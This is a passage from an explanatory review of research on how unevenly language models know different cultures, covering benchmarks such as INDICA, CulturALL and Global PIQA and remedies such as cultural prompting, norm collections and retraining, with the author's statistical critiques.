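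Much of this pattern depends on Qwen. The other three Chinese models ended up near neutral or slightly against China, and six out of seven could easily be chance (p = 0.125 in Bladon and Bent's own test). They also acknowledge that the earlier models may have had preferences that the questions didn't bring out. The title of their paper is therefore too strong. Qwen's change is good evidence that post-training can create a national bias that wasn't visible before, but the study doesn't rule out the corpus as a source of bias, and sympathies in a border dispute may not work like assumptions about weddings.

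The effect of post-training on how models handle everyday norms varies by model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) looked at cases where a cultural norm conflicts with what an individual wants. Post-training made the DeepSeek and Mistral models follow the norm more often, while Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen became more likely to allow the personal preference.

Nayeem and Rafiei found a more consistent pattern in language. American forms were more common than British ones in all 21 public post-training datasets they checked, with a 76% share overall and 87% in one group of safety data. Models also gave British forms a lower probability than American ones in otherwise identical sentences, and this gap was larger after post-training in all five model families. Nayeem and Rafiei point out that only a controlled experiment could show that post-training caused the increase. The same applies to Ryan and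 colleagues' results, because the models they used were trained by other people and differed in many ways at once.

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers trained two models towards left-wing or right-wing views, and the models' opinions shifted in every language tested. This shows that post-training can change a model's opinions and that the change can spread across languages, at least Western ones. To find out how much raters matter for cultural defaults, researchers could take identical copies of a model, train each on ratings from a different country, and then ask each copy about a wedding without saying where it takes place.

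## How unevenly do language models know different cultures?

Researchers test how well a language model knows different cultures in two basic ways. They look for coverage gaps by naming the culture in the question, as in "What colour is a traditional wedding dress in India?", and comparing the model's accuracy across cultures. They look for default biases by naming no culture, offering several answers that are each correct in some culture, and counting how often the model picks each one.

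Depending on the study, leading models have recently answered from about 15% to over 90% of questions about local life correctly. Much of this range comes from how researchers wrote and marked the questions, so a score means little on its own. Comparing cultures within one test is more informative, although that has problems too.

### Five countries, five languages

Shen and colleagues ran the first kind of test on models from 2023, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. For each country, they used 125 fill-in-the-blank questions from an earlier dataset, GeoMLAMA, on matters such as which side of a car the driver sits on. Random guessing would have scored about 25%. The table shows GPT-4's scores in English and in a local language.

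| Country | Asked in English | Asked in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 81% | – |
| China | 85% | 89% (Chinese) |
| India | 81% | 70% (Hindi) |
| Iran | 44% | 51% (Farsi) |
| Kenya | 53% | 45% (Swahili) |

GPT-4 did as well on China and India as on the United States, so the unevenness isn't simply a gap between the West and everyone else. Performance was weaker on Iran and Kenya. In English, all eight models had their lowest score, or tied for their lowest, on Iran.

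GPT-4 gained seven points on questions about Iran when asked in Farsi, but that is only about nine questions, and most of the other models did worse in the local language. Weak language skills probably explain much of the drop. GPT-3.5 averaged 69% across the five countries in English and only 42% in Hindi. Even in Hindi, it got 59% of the questions about India right, compared with 40% or less for every other country. Being asked in Hindi may have helped it with Indian customs, but its poor Hindi lowered its score by more.

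The local language helped more on a different task, in which the model read a sentence about a custom and named the country missing from it. GPT-4's accuracy on Kenya rose from 45% in English to 61% in Swahili.

### Piggy banks and susu boxes

Earlier systems were similarly uneven on Palta and Rudinger's small test of food customs, doing well on American customs and poorly on those of other countries. In *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) ran both basic tests on the same material. Their 175 questions each come in three versions, one set in Ghana, one in the United States and one in neither. One question is about where to save coins, for which Americans would use a piggy bank and Ghanaians a susu box.

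Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, chose questions from existing commonsense tests that Ghanaians seemed likely to answer differently. Volunteers from Ghana and the United States then wrote and rated new answers. Each question in the main test has four options: a good Ghanaian answer, a good American answer, and a bad answer from each group.

When the question mentioned neither country, Meta's Llama 3 70B chose the American answer 69% of the time and the Ghanaian one 23% of the time. When the researchers showed it the four options without a question, it chose the American and Ghanaian answers equally often, so it wasn't just responding to how the American answers were worded.

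When the question did indicate a country, Llama 3 got 77% right for the United States and 60% for Ghana. Some of this gap seems to come from the same pull towards American answers rather than from missing knowledge about Ghana. With the American options removed, the model chose correctly between the two Ghanaian ones 88% of the time. Easier guessing explains only part of this increase, since a model that knew 47% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 60% with four options and 73% with two. Llama 3 evidently recognised many Ghanaian answers that it did not choose when an American one was available.

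Some questions only hinted at the country. One asked how Kojo could make Bronya feel more magical for his family. Kojo is a common Ghanaian name, and Bronya means Christmas. The Ghanaian volunteers preferred plenty of food, drinks and games, but five of the seven models chose a decorated tree and presents.

Acquaye and colleagues picked questions where they expected the countries to differ, so these percentages don't measure how often a Ghanaian would get an American answer in ordinary use. Their volunteers were also mostly young.

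### Five regions of India

Both studies treat a country as having one set of customs. Madhusudan and colleagues built a test called INDICA to find out how far this is true of India, and whether models know how customs differ between its regions.

The researchers started from a standard anthropological list of cultural topics, chose eight areas of everyday life, including food, clothing, festivals and traffic, and wrote 611 questions about them with help from GPT-4. They recruited five people from each of five regions, all of whom had lived there for most of their lives, and asked each person every question. If at least four of a region's five people gave equivalent answers, that became the region's gold answer. Of the 611 questions, 515 had a gold answer in at least one region, which produced 1,630 pairs of a question and a regional answer.

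By this standard, people within each of the five regions agreed on an answer to 132 questions, but all five regions gave the same answer to only 52. People in the North, West and Centre said shops most often offer discounts at Diwali, people in the South said Diwali and Pongal, and people in the East said Durga Puja. When asked about harvest festival games, people in the South named the bull-taming sport *jallikattu*, while people in Central India named kite flying. Regions agreed most often about traffic, where the same rules apply nationwide, and least often about festivals.

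Five people is a tiny sample for a region with a population in the hundreds of millions. To see what difference this makes, suppose that 80% of people in every region follow the same custom. The chance that at least four out of five randomly chosen people will name it is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.74

and the chance that this happens in all five regions is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. The test would therefore usually fail to find a custom that most of India shares, which is a good reason to ignore the questions that some regions left unsettled. The opposite mistake is much less likely. If only 30% of a region follows a custom, the chance of four or more out of five people naming it is about 3%. Sampling error alone can't easily explain why regions gave different answers to 80 of the 132 questions.

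Strict marking may explain some of the disagreement, though. The researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations, and "jewelry" and "bangles" as different gifts for new parents, although bangles are jewellery. Regional differences in India are clearly common, but 39% probably underestimates how often the regions agree.

The participants were also people who do online surveys in English, and rural Indians might have given different answers. A region like the South includes several states with their own languages and cuisines.

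### What models know about the regions

Madhusudan and colleagues tested coverage by naming the region in each question ("In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?") and letting the models answer in their own words. They asked each question 30 times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and its marks matched those of human markers on 87% to 88% of a sample. These are the results for all eight models.

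| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | 20.9% | 61.3% | 17.8% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 19.6% | 65.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 67.6% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 17.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.2% | 68.4% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.9% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 75.3% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 75.3% | 11.3% |

With half a point for each partly correct answer, every model scores between 49% and 53%.

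The first column greatly understates what the models know. An answer had to match the region's gold answer without significant additions, and models tend to add things. Of 100 partly correct answers from Claude that the researchers checked, 89 included too much, one left something out and ten did both. For example, the gold answer for West India was to avoid wearing black on auspicious holidays. Models included that, but added mourning, the new moon and particular days of the week.

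Claude and Gemini gave the fewest correct answers and also the fewest incorrect ones, while Qwen gave the most of both. Ranking the models by the first column would therefore reward short answers more than knowledge. Shen and colleagues' marking had the opposite fault, because they accepted any output that contained a correct answer, however much else it contained.

Madhusudan and colleagues think the extra material shows a generic idea of India instead of regional knowledge. That may be right, but a model could also add true details that five people didn't think to mention, and the marks don't distinguish between these two explanations.

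Each model's accuracy differed by only three to five points between its best region and its worst. At least by this measure, each model had about equal knowledge of every region.

When the question didn't name a region, the models chose some regions' answers more often than others. This second test used 79 questions to which at least three regions had given different answers, and offered those answers as options. A model with no preference would choose each region's answer about 20% of the time. The table gives the range across the eight models.

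| Region | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Central | 25–29% |
| North | 22–26% |
| South | 17–20% |
| East | 13–19% |
| West | 13–18% |

This is a default bias within one country, and there is little sign that a coverage gap explains it. The researchers point to Hindi, which people speak mainly in the North and Centre and which dominates Indian online writing and films. Alternatively, the models may have been picking whatever is most common across India, since the Centre's answers often matched those of other regions. But the West's answers often matched too, and the models chose those less often than expected.

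The evidence for this bias is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. Madhusudan and colleagues calculate that the pattern would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but they seem to have counted 30 repeats of each question as separate evidence. If each model had made only 79 choices, even the most uneven shares in the table would not be statistically significant. All eight models leaned the same way, which makes the bias more believable, though they may have been trained on much the same text.

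### Why one test gives 44% and another over 90%

Newer tests cover many more cultures, and their results appear to conflict. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has 2,610 questions in 14 languages about 51 countries and regions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, answered only 44% correctly. Without web search it got 38%, about the same as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

These scores are low largely by design. The researchers tried each draft question on three models from 2024. If at least two answered correctly, a person tried to make the question harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with a little-known hiking trail there, or by combining the entry requirements for two places in one question. Finally, the researchers removed any question that all 15 of their model set-ups got right. The 44% therefore describes performance on questions selected to be hard for models.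 Many of these questions also test facts that most people would look up, such as visa rules, rather than commonsense knowledge.

CulturALL also found the opposite of Shen and colleagues' result about language. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored eight points higher when it read the questions in their original language than when it read English translations. Models may have become better at languages other than English since 2023, but the two studies also translated in opposite directions. Shen and colleagues used a program to translate English questions into other languages, while CulturALL's questions were written in other languages and then translated into English. In both studies, models mostly did better in the language in which people had written the questions. Translation into English may also have removed a clue to the country, which CulturALL's writers deliberately avoided naming. A question in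 Vietnamese, for example, is probably about Vietnam.

The question writers' backgrounds also matter. CulturALL relied on 15 volunteers, and those responsible for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese people who had studied the language. Some other questions began as posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. These questions could easily reflect what Chinese travellers notice abroad, which may differ from what locals take for granted.

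*Global PIQA* (2025) tests commonsense knowledge with questions that more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote or checked in languages they speak. One group read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. The first part of the test has 100 questions written specifically for each of 136 language varieties, and about 60% of them involve local foods, customs or other cultural details. The second part has 103 questions translated into 131 varieties, on topics meant to be the same for everyone, such as how objects behave.

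The project's latest results include 2026 models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, some of which averaged more than 90% on both parts. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

Global PIQA's local questions are much easier than INDICA's or CulturALL's, because the model only has to choose between two answers, one of which is clearly wrong. Suppose a model answers that shops in East India offer discounts at Durga Puja, Diwali and New Year. INDICA would probably mark that as partly correct, but the model would get full marks on a question that offered only Durga Puja and the monsoon.

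Some scores were also very low, despite the high average. Gemma 4 31B, the best openly available model, averaged 88% on the translated questions in European languages but 61% in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Even the best closed system scored 68 points lower in its weakest language than in its strongest.

Using both parts of the test can help to separate ignorance of a language from ignorance of a culture. The scores need adjusting first, because the translated questions have four options and the local ones have two. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses randomly among L options on the rest, then

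score = k + (1 − k)/L, so k = (score − 1/L) / (1 − 1/L)

The best scores in Lingala, a language of central Africa, were 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones, which correspond to knowing about 89% and 44% of the answers. The models could evidently read Lingala, but they knew much less about its speakers' everyday lives. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best scores were 33% and 65%, which correspond to knowing about 11% and 30% of the answers. The models could barely understand the Ekpeye questions, so their scores are weak evidence of what they know about Ekpeye customs.

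These comparisons are rough. A different group wrote the local questions for each language, and some groups may have written harder ones. With only 100 questions, a score of 72% could easily be off by several points.

Even some of the questions meant to be universal were hard to translate. The organisers dropped one about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. They also removed two about compass directions from the Ekpeye set because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west.

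### Who decides which answer is right?

Most of these tests take their gold answers from agreement among a few people. Acquaye and colleagues kept a question only if at least three quarters of each group chose the same answer, which ruled out 50 of their 225 questions. INDICA uses a similar threshold of four out of five. Such rules make the gold answers more reliable, but they also remove whatever people in the group disagree about, so a model could score 100% without knowing which customs Ghanaians argue over.

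A group's majority answer can also hide the answers of minorities within it. Acquaye and colleagues warn that their gold answers may reflect Ghana's larger ethnic groups. INDICA's question about discounts shows how this could happen in India. If a test accepted only one answer for the whole country, it would probably be Diwali, and a model that correctly told someone in the East to wait for Durga Puja would lose a point.

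The official answers to commonsense tests can be unreliable even without a cultural divide. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of them. A very high score on such a test may partly mean that the model has learned to answer as the test's writers would.

The wording and format of a question can also affect the result. When Shen and colleagues rephrased their prompts, reordered the options and changed the labels for true and false, results varied by about five points on average. That is more than the gap between China and the United States in GPT-4's scores, but far less than the gap between the United States and Iran.

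*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examined tests of cultural values and found that models' apparent values shifted when the format of the questions changed. How closely a model matched a culture on some issues poorly predicted how closely it matched that culture on others, and telling it to answer from a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects.

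Tests of knowledge may be more stable than tests of default bias. A model that has learned which side of the car Chinese drivers sit on should give the same answer however someone phrases the question. When a question names no culture, several answers are right, so small changes in wording can more easily change which one the model picks. Results about default bias therefore need more checks than results about coverage. Two useful checks were INDICA's shuffling of the options and Acquaye and colleagues' trial without the questions.

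### Is trivia culture?

Some critics think that better questions won't solve the problem. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou and colleagues argue that AI researchers' tests reduce culture to lists of facts about nations because the researchers lack a theory of culture. People also use customs to show respect, make jokes or mark who belongs, and they change those customs as they use them. A model might know that Japanese people bring gifts when they visit, yet be no help to a visitor who has forgotten to bring one.

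Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of this research should aim instead at localization, or adapting a product to its users in a particular place. But that aim also partly justifies testing models on trivia, because someone who asks how much to tip in Delhi needs the right fact, whatever else the model understands. Fact tests are a reasonable way to find out what a model doesn't know, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model will behave sensibly. Miao and colleagues found, for instance, that models often recognise a user's country but don't use its units.

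One response is to test more aspects of culture. *CultureScope* (2025) divides culture into 140 dimensions, from public matters such as geography and festivals, through habits, down to values and social structure. This would cover some of what a quiz about food leaves out, but it still treats knowledge of a culture as a set of separate items, each of which a model has or lacks.

*Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argues that researchers should test whether a system is aware that practices vary, and whether it can explain and negotiate differences with a user. These skills could help a system deal with a culture it knew little about. They would also be useful when it did know the user's background, because cultures change.

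A 2026 study, *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, tries to quantify part of this idea by examining how eight models represent the spread of customs across 170 countries in nine areas of life, such as food, religion and currency. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, explains the method. The researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives to each possible answer. They then calculate how similar each pair of countries is. This resembles the cultural consensus model's test for a shared answer key, but it compares countries instead of people.

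Two numbers summarise the result: roughly how many patterns of answers there are, and how much the countries overlap. Currency has many patterns and little overlap, because most countries have their own. House numbers have few patterns, which nearly all countries share. Religion also has few patterns, but countries fall into separate blocs. Food should have many patterns and a lot of overlap, because neighbouring countries share ingredients and ways of cooking.

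All eight models put food in the same category as currency, as if each country's cuisine were unique to it. They may have learned to associate countries with national dishes, such as Japan with sushi, without learning what Japanese food has in common with Korean food. Bigger models were not reliably better. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better than the one with 70 billion.

The human standard for this test is rather weak. It came from 80 people, five from each of 16 world regions, who ranked the nine areas by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. Their rankings reflect beliefs about other countries, which may be wrong. According to MBZUAI, they also placed national dishes near currency, among the areas they expected to vary most, so they and the models roughly agreed on that point.

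The researchers also tested whether their measure predicts anything useful. They had six models recommend recipes to simulated users based on the breakfast habits of ten real volunteers. The Llama models, which had done well on the measure, asked better questions and made more suitable suggestions than the Gemma models, which had done well on tests of facts. This gives some support to critics of trivia tests, but six models from a few families are too few to settle the matter. Seven of the volunteers read some of the conversations and found the recipes repetitive and clichéd. The study used only English and left out the large closed models.

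### Comparing models with a crowd

Nguyen and colleagues address the other problem, gold answers. They gave 35 models the 4,407 claims from Whiting and Watts's study and asked the same two questions, one about the respondent's own opinion and one about other people's.

The researchers first treated each model as one more participant and calculated its commonsensicality, a score that combines how often a participant agrees with the majority and how accurately they predict the majority's view. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best model, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third.

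Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. A tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about nine points. But a model's commonsensicality score had no clear relationship to how much people liked using it. On a website where users compare two models' answers, they preferred a version of GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 about 63% of the time, although the two had almost the same score.

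This first comparison in effect still uses a gold answer, the majority's view. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. It lost credit for disagreeing, although almost half of the human raters did too. A low score can therefore mean that a model predicts people's views poorly, or that it predicts them well but gives a different answer itself. The models answered the two questions differently only about 10% of the time, mostly for aphorisms like this one.

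The second comparison avoids the problem by looking at how divided people are. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, the researchers treat it as a population in which 70% of people say yes. They can then score each claim for this imaginary population as they do for the real one. For the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country", 95% of GPT-3.5's imaginary people agreed, but only 40% expected others to. That gives a consensus of 0.90, an awareness of 0.40 and a commonsensicality of √(0.90 × 0.40), or 0.60. The claim's commonsensicality among the real raters was 0.83.

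A good model should give high scores to claims that people find obvious and low scores to claims they disagree about. The highest correlation between a model's scores and people's was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between random halves of the human raters.

That benchmark makes the models look better than they are. Each half had half as many raters per claim as the full sample used to judge the models, so its scores were noisier. By a standard statistical formula, if two halves correlate at 0.60, two samples the size of the full one should correlate at about 0.75. A model that matched the whole population's views exactly would correlate with the full sample at √0.75, or about 0.87. So even the best models were far from predicting which claims Americans agree about.

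Newer models were sometimes worse at this. The correlation fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. Nguyen and colleagues suspect post-training, which tends to push a model towards a single confident answer. Many models gave "yes" a probability close to 0 or 1, as if everyone in the population thought the same. Such a model could still do well on a test with gold answers, where it only has to rank the right answer first, but it would be a poor guide to whether a belief is nearly universal or divides people evenly.

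Most of the models that Nguyen and colleagues name date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better. For questions about culture, the bigger limitation is that all the human raters lived in the United States. The method would work with any population, so researchers could also collect ratings in India and Kenya and compare how well a model reproduces the disagreements among raters in each country.

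## Can the bias be reduced, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried four main remedies for cultural bias: storing each custom with the group that follows it, naming the culture in the prompt, training the model on material about more cultures, and letting the user supply the missing context. Each has improved results on at least one test but also has a drawback.

### Storing the group with the statement

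A triple that links wedding dresses to white doesn't specify whose weddings it describes, so newer collections also record the group. In *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) built CANDLE, a collection of 1.1 million English sentences from the web. They sorted each sentence into one of 386 groups: 272 places, 14 religions and 100 occupations.

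Their program searched the eight billion sentences of the web corpus C4 for statements about food in 196 countries. It first kept the 300 million sentences that mentioned a country or its people. It then applied rules adapted from GenericsKB to discard sentences about particular occasions, such as "I visited Germany to eat currywurst", which left 13 million. Next, a language model judged whether "This text is about food" followed from each sentence, and 769,000 passed. The program grouped sentences with similar meanings, GPT-3 wrote a summary of each group, and the program marked the main concepts. Finally, it ranked the groups and kept about 8,800.

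The ranking averages four scores: how common a statement is, how specific, how relevant to the topic and how distinctive. Distinctiveness depends on this ratio:

all sentences on the topic / sentences that make a similar claim about any group

Suppose that of 10,000 sentences about food, 2,000 claim that some country's food is good and only 20 mention fermented cabbage. Dividing the total by each count gives 5 for the claim that the food is good and 500 for fermented cabbage, so the cabbage ranks higher.

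This removes platitudes, but it also favours whatever makes a group look unusual. CANDLE's sentences about Chinese clothing include one about ancient emperors wearing yellow. When the researchers prompted GPT-3 on the same topic, it produced a sentence about people in China wearing coats and scarves in winter. That is closer to daily life, but it's true of most cold places.

CANDLE did help GPT-3 with 500 multiple-choice questions from online culture quizzes. GPT-3 got 77.0% right on its own and 81.4% when the researchers added the two most relevant CANDLE sentences to each question.

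In *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, three of CANDLE's four creators (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024) later used GPT-3.5 instead of the web to produce MANGO, a collection of 167,000 statements, for about $112. For example, when they prompted GPT-3.5 for statements in which one of the cultures was Japan, it wrote that tipping is uncommon there but expected in the United States. Other prompts named a concept, such as chopsticks, and GPT-3.5 supplied the cultures.

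A program then grouped similar replies. One group contained nine replies about tipping in Japan, which GPT-3.5 summarised in a sentence calling tipping uncommon and possibly rude, though only four of the nine had mentioned rudeness. All nine came from GPT-3.5, so the count shows how often the model gave a similar reply, not how many Japanese people agree.

MANGO covers about 11,000 cultures, but many of the labels overlap, such as "Japan" and "Japanese culture". The United States has about 9,100 statements, twice as many as Japan, the second-highest country. Raters found MANGO slightly more accurate and slightly less stereotyped than CANDLE, although a fifth of them were unfamiliar with the cultures they were rating. Users can't check a MANGO statement against a source web page, as they can with a CANDLE sentence.

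### Situations and sequences

Knowing the country is often not enough, because customs also depend on who is doing what and where. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 norms, each with conditions such as the setting, a person's role and age, or the country. For example, a customer may drink coffee in a café, but a barista on duty may not. Conditions can also interact. A waiter may drink soda, and people may usually drink it while working, but a waiter may not do so while working.

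Everyone who wrote NormBank's norms was in the United States, and other raters judged only about half of a sample fully correct. One writer knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year, but a rater who didn't know the custom marked it as unexpected. Adding a culture can also produce a new overgeneralisation. One example from Ziems and colleagues is that people in an Islamic context may not dance in public with the opposite sex, which is true of some Muslim communities but not others.

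Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, argue that customs are also sequences of actions. They used GPT-4o to build the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, which covers China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. Each triple in the graph links two actions by one of five relations: what a person needs to do first, what they will want to do next, what others will want to do next, how the action affects the person, and how it affects others.

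Suppose GPT-4o, prompted about breakfast in Indonesia, writes that someone who buys vegetables at the market will next want to make fried rice. The program prompts it for the steps in between, such as washing and chopping the vegetables, and then for what happens after the rice is ready, such as the cook calling the family to eat. If a new action closely resembles one already in the graph, the program reuses the old one, which joins the two chains. The program repeats this expansion three times, and the resulting English chains about Indonesia average about 11 steps.

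Indonesian raters judged 81% of the English statements about their country correct, but only 40% specific to Indonesia. The example isn't culturally specific, because people wash and chop vegetables everywhere. GPT-4o's statements about China, Egypt and Japan were more often correct and more often culturally specific in English than in the local language. For Egypt, 57% of the English statements were specific to the country, compared with 13% of the Arabic ones.

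Tonga and colleagues gave statements and chains from the graph to 12 small models answering questions about Indonesian and Arab customs. Average accuracy changed by −1.5 to +1.2 percentage points, depending on the test and the kind of material. Some models gained or lost much more. With Arabic statements, one Qwen model rose from 49% to 60% on the Arab questions, while a Gemma model fell from 57% to 43%. The graph was more useful for writing stories in English. Raters found that it made the stories truer to the culture for all three models tested.

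### Can a model's own statements correct it?

In one test of MANGO, an American called John wants to leave a tip in a Tokyo restaurant, and GPT-3.5 has to write his Japanese friend Kenji's reply. On its own, the model had Kenji thank John for his generosity. When the researchers added MANGO's sentence about tipping, the model had Kenji tell John not to leave a tip.

GPT-3.5 had generated that sentence itself. It had information about the Japanese custom but had followed the American one in its answer, much as GPT-4o had information about green pumpkins and still answered "orange". A graph built from a biased model's output can therefore correct some of that model's answers by supplying information that the model already contains but didn't use.

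A model's own statements can't supply what it doesn't know. In CANDLE's evaluation, GPT-3's quiz score fell slightly, from 77.0% to 75.4%, with sentences it had written itself, but rose with sentences from the web. Tonga and colleagues used GPT-4o's statements to help weaker models, so their results don't settle whether a model's own statements can help it.

Reminders can also make a model overdo cultural references. In another of MANGO's test conversations, a Tunisian visitor is planning his birthday with a friend in Tokyo. Without a reminder, GPT-3.5 had the friend suggest drinks and nightlife. When given a sentence about Japanese birthday rituals, it had the friend suggest a visit to a shrine and a fortune-telling ceremony. The second version sounds more like a guidebook than a friend talking, but all three raters preferred it overall.

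### Naming the culture in the prompt

A simpler remedy, called cultural prompting, is to tell the model whose viewpoint to take. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's models ten questions from international values surveys. They told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country, and repeated this for 107 countries and territories.

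They placed the answers on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Bias is the straight-line distance between the model's position and the country's:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Asking GPT-4o to answer as a person from a named country reduced the average distance between its answers and that country's values from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But it grew or stayed the same for 29% of countries. For Finland, whose values were already close to GPT-4o's default answers, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

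Results also differ between models. *The American Ghost in the Machine* compared models with countries on six scores of national culture, such as individualism. By its figures, cultural prompting brought GPT-5 about 14% closer to the countries overall but moved Llama 3.1 about 38% further away. For all the models taken together, cultural prompting made the match worse for France and Iran.

Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can move its answers in the right direction but too far. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it almost never answered "morally unacceptable". When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, it gave that answer 73.9% of the time, although only about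 31% of Russians do. It also wrongly stated that most Russians would disapprove. Durmus and colleagues warn that such answers may reflect stereotypes. Asking in Russian without naming the country didn't bring the model's answers close to those of Russians.

Newer models have the opposite problem with many everyday norms. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as reading a newspaper or flirting in various places. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

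The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading. This difference may explain the contrast with the Russian example, because people write a lot about how sexual norms differ and little about where one may read a newspaper. Naming a country could then make a model caricature its sexual norms but hardly change the model's answers about everyday acts such as reading.

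When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Those ratings were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey.

### Stating the norm itself

A user can describe the custom instead of only naming the country. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,600 short stories based on etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a dinner party to show he enjoyed it. The model must decide whether this is acceptable, given either the country (Egypt), a general value (appreciating the host's effort) or the rule (leave a little food to show appreciation).

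When told only the country, the best models were right about 55% of the time. When told the rule, GPT-4 was right 88% of the time, compared with 96% for two people. Models did worse when a character broke a norm than when the character followed one, possibly because post-training inclines them to agree.

Those models are now old. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on three newer models, using 9,261 situations from the same source, the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work. The models gave advice in their own words, and two other language models judged whether it fitted the documented custom. In one situation, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The custom is for the host to put it aside and open it later.

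When no country was named, 40%–52% of the answers fitted the custom. Naming the country raised this to 58%–75%, and also stating the custom raised it to 93%–96%. Models are evidently now good at following a norm they are given.

The models also follow false claims about customs. When the prompt stated that Indonesians open presents immediately, or made a similar false claim about another country, only 16% to 43% of the answers fitted the real custom. This was worse than giving the models no information. They often answered wrongly about customs that they had described correctly when the prompt named only the country.

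The models' accuracy depended heavily on how the false norm was presented. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, all three models gave the right advice less than 8% of the time. When the user added that they weren't sure about it, the rate rose to between 43% and 91%.

Collections like MANGO and NormBank have this problem too, because a system that looks up a statement in one presents it to the model as information from a source. A mistake in the collection could then override correct information the model learned in training.

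### Training on more cultures

The remedies discussed so far leave the model itself unchanged. In *GD-COMET*, Bhatia and Shwartz (2023) instead retrained COMeT, the model that generates commonsense triples. They trained its underlying language model first on 770,000 sentences from CANDLE and then on a newer version of ATOMIC. The original COMeT interpreted eating a "dutch baby" literally, while GD-COMET identified it as a German pancake.

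Students from India, South Korea, Nigeria, Iran and Indonesia rated GD-COMET's statements about their own cultures higher than COMeT's. Bhatia and Shwartz then used each model to help a third model answer questions about film scenes from different regions. Accuracy was 63.5% with GD-COMET and 59.6% with COMeT. It rose most for African scenes, by seven points, and by three for Western ones, so learning about other cultures did not reduce accuracy on Western scenes. But CANDLE consists of English web pages, many of them probably written by people outside the cultures they describe, and Bhatia and Shwartz warn that GD-COMET may have picked up their stereotypes.

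Arif and colleagues trained their three models on sample answers about 67 countries, which a DeepSeek model wrote based on the Cultural Atlas. They also tried training that included false norms and answers correcting them. The table shows the share of two models' answers that fitted the real custom when the prompt gave the country alone, with a true norm, or with a false norm.

| Model | Training | Country only | True norm | False norm |
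|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 59% | 93% | 17% |
| | Countries only | 70% | 100% | 6% |
| | Countries and false norms | 70% | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None | 74% | 95% | 41% |
| | Countries only | 78% | 100% | 15% |
| | Countries and false norms | 77% | 90% | 92% |

Training on information about countries alone improved the models' knowledge of customs but also made them more likely to accept false norms. Adding false norms to the training data fixed this, even for eight countries not in the training data, but the models then rejected some true norms. They are therefore more likely to contradict a user who accurately describes their own community's custom.

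Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often people or databases give the model false norms. If f is the share that are false, then for Llama the untrained and fully trained models do equally well when

93.3(1 − f) + 17.3f = 86.9(1 − f) + 85.4f

which gives f ≈ 0.09. The training pays off if more than about one stated norm in 11 is false. Indonesian raters rejected about a fifth of the statements about their country in Tonga and colleagues' graph, so a model that relies on such a graph would probably benefit. A model that mostly hears from people about their own customs might not.

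### Guessing, asking and giving several answers

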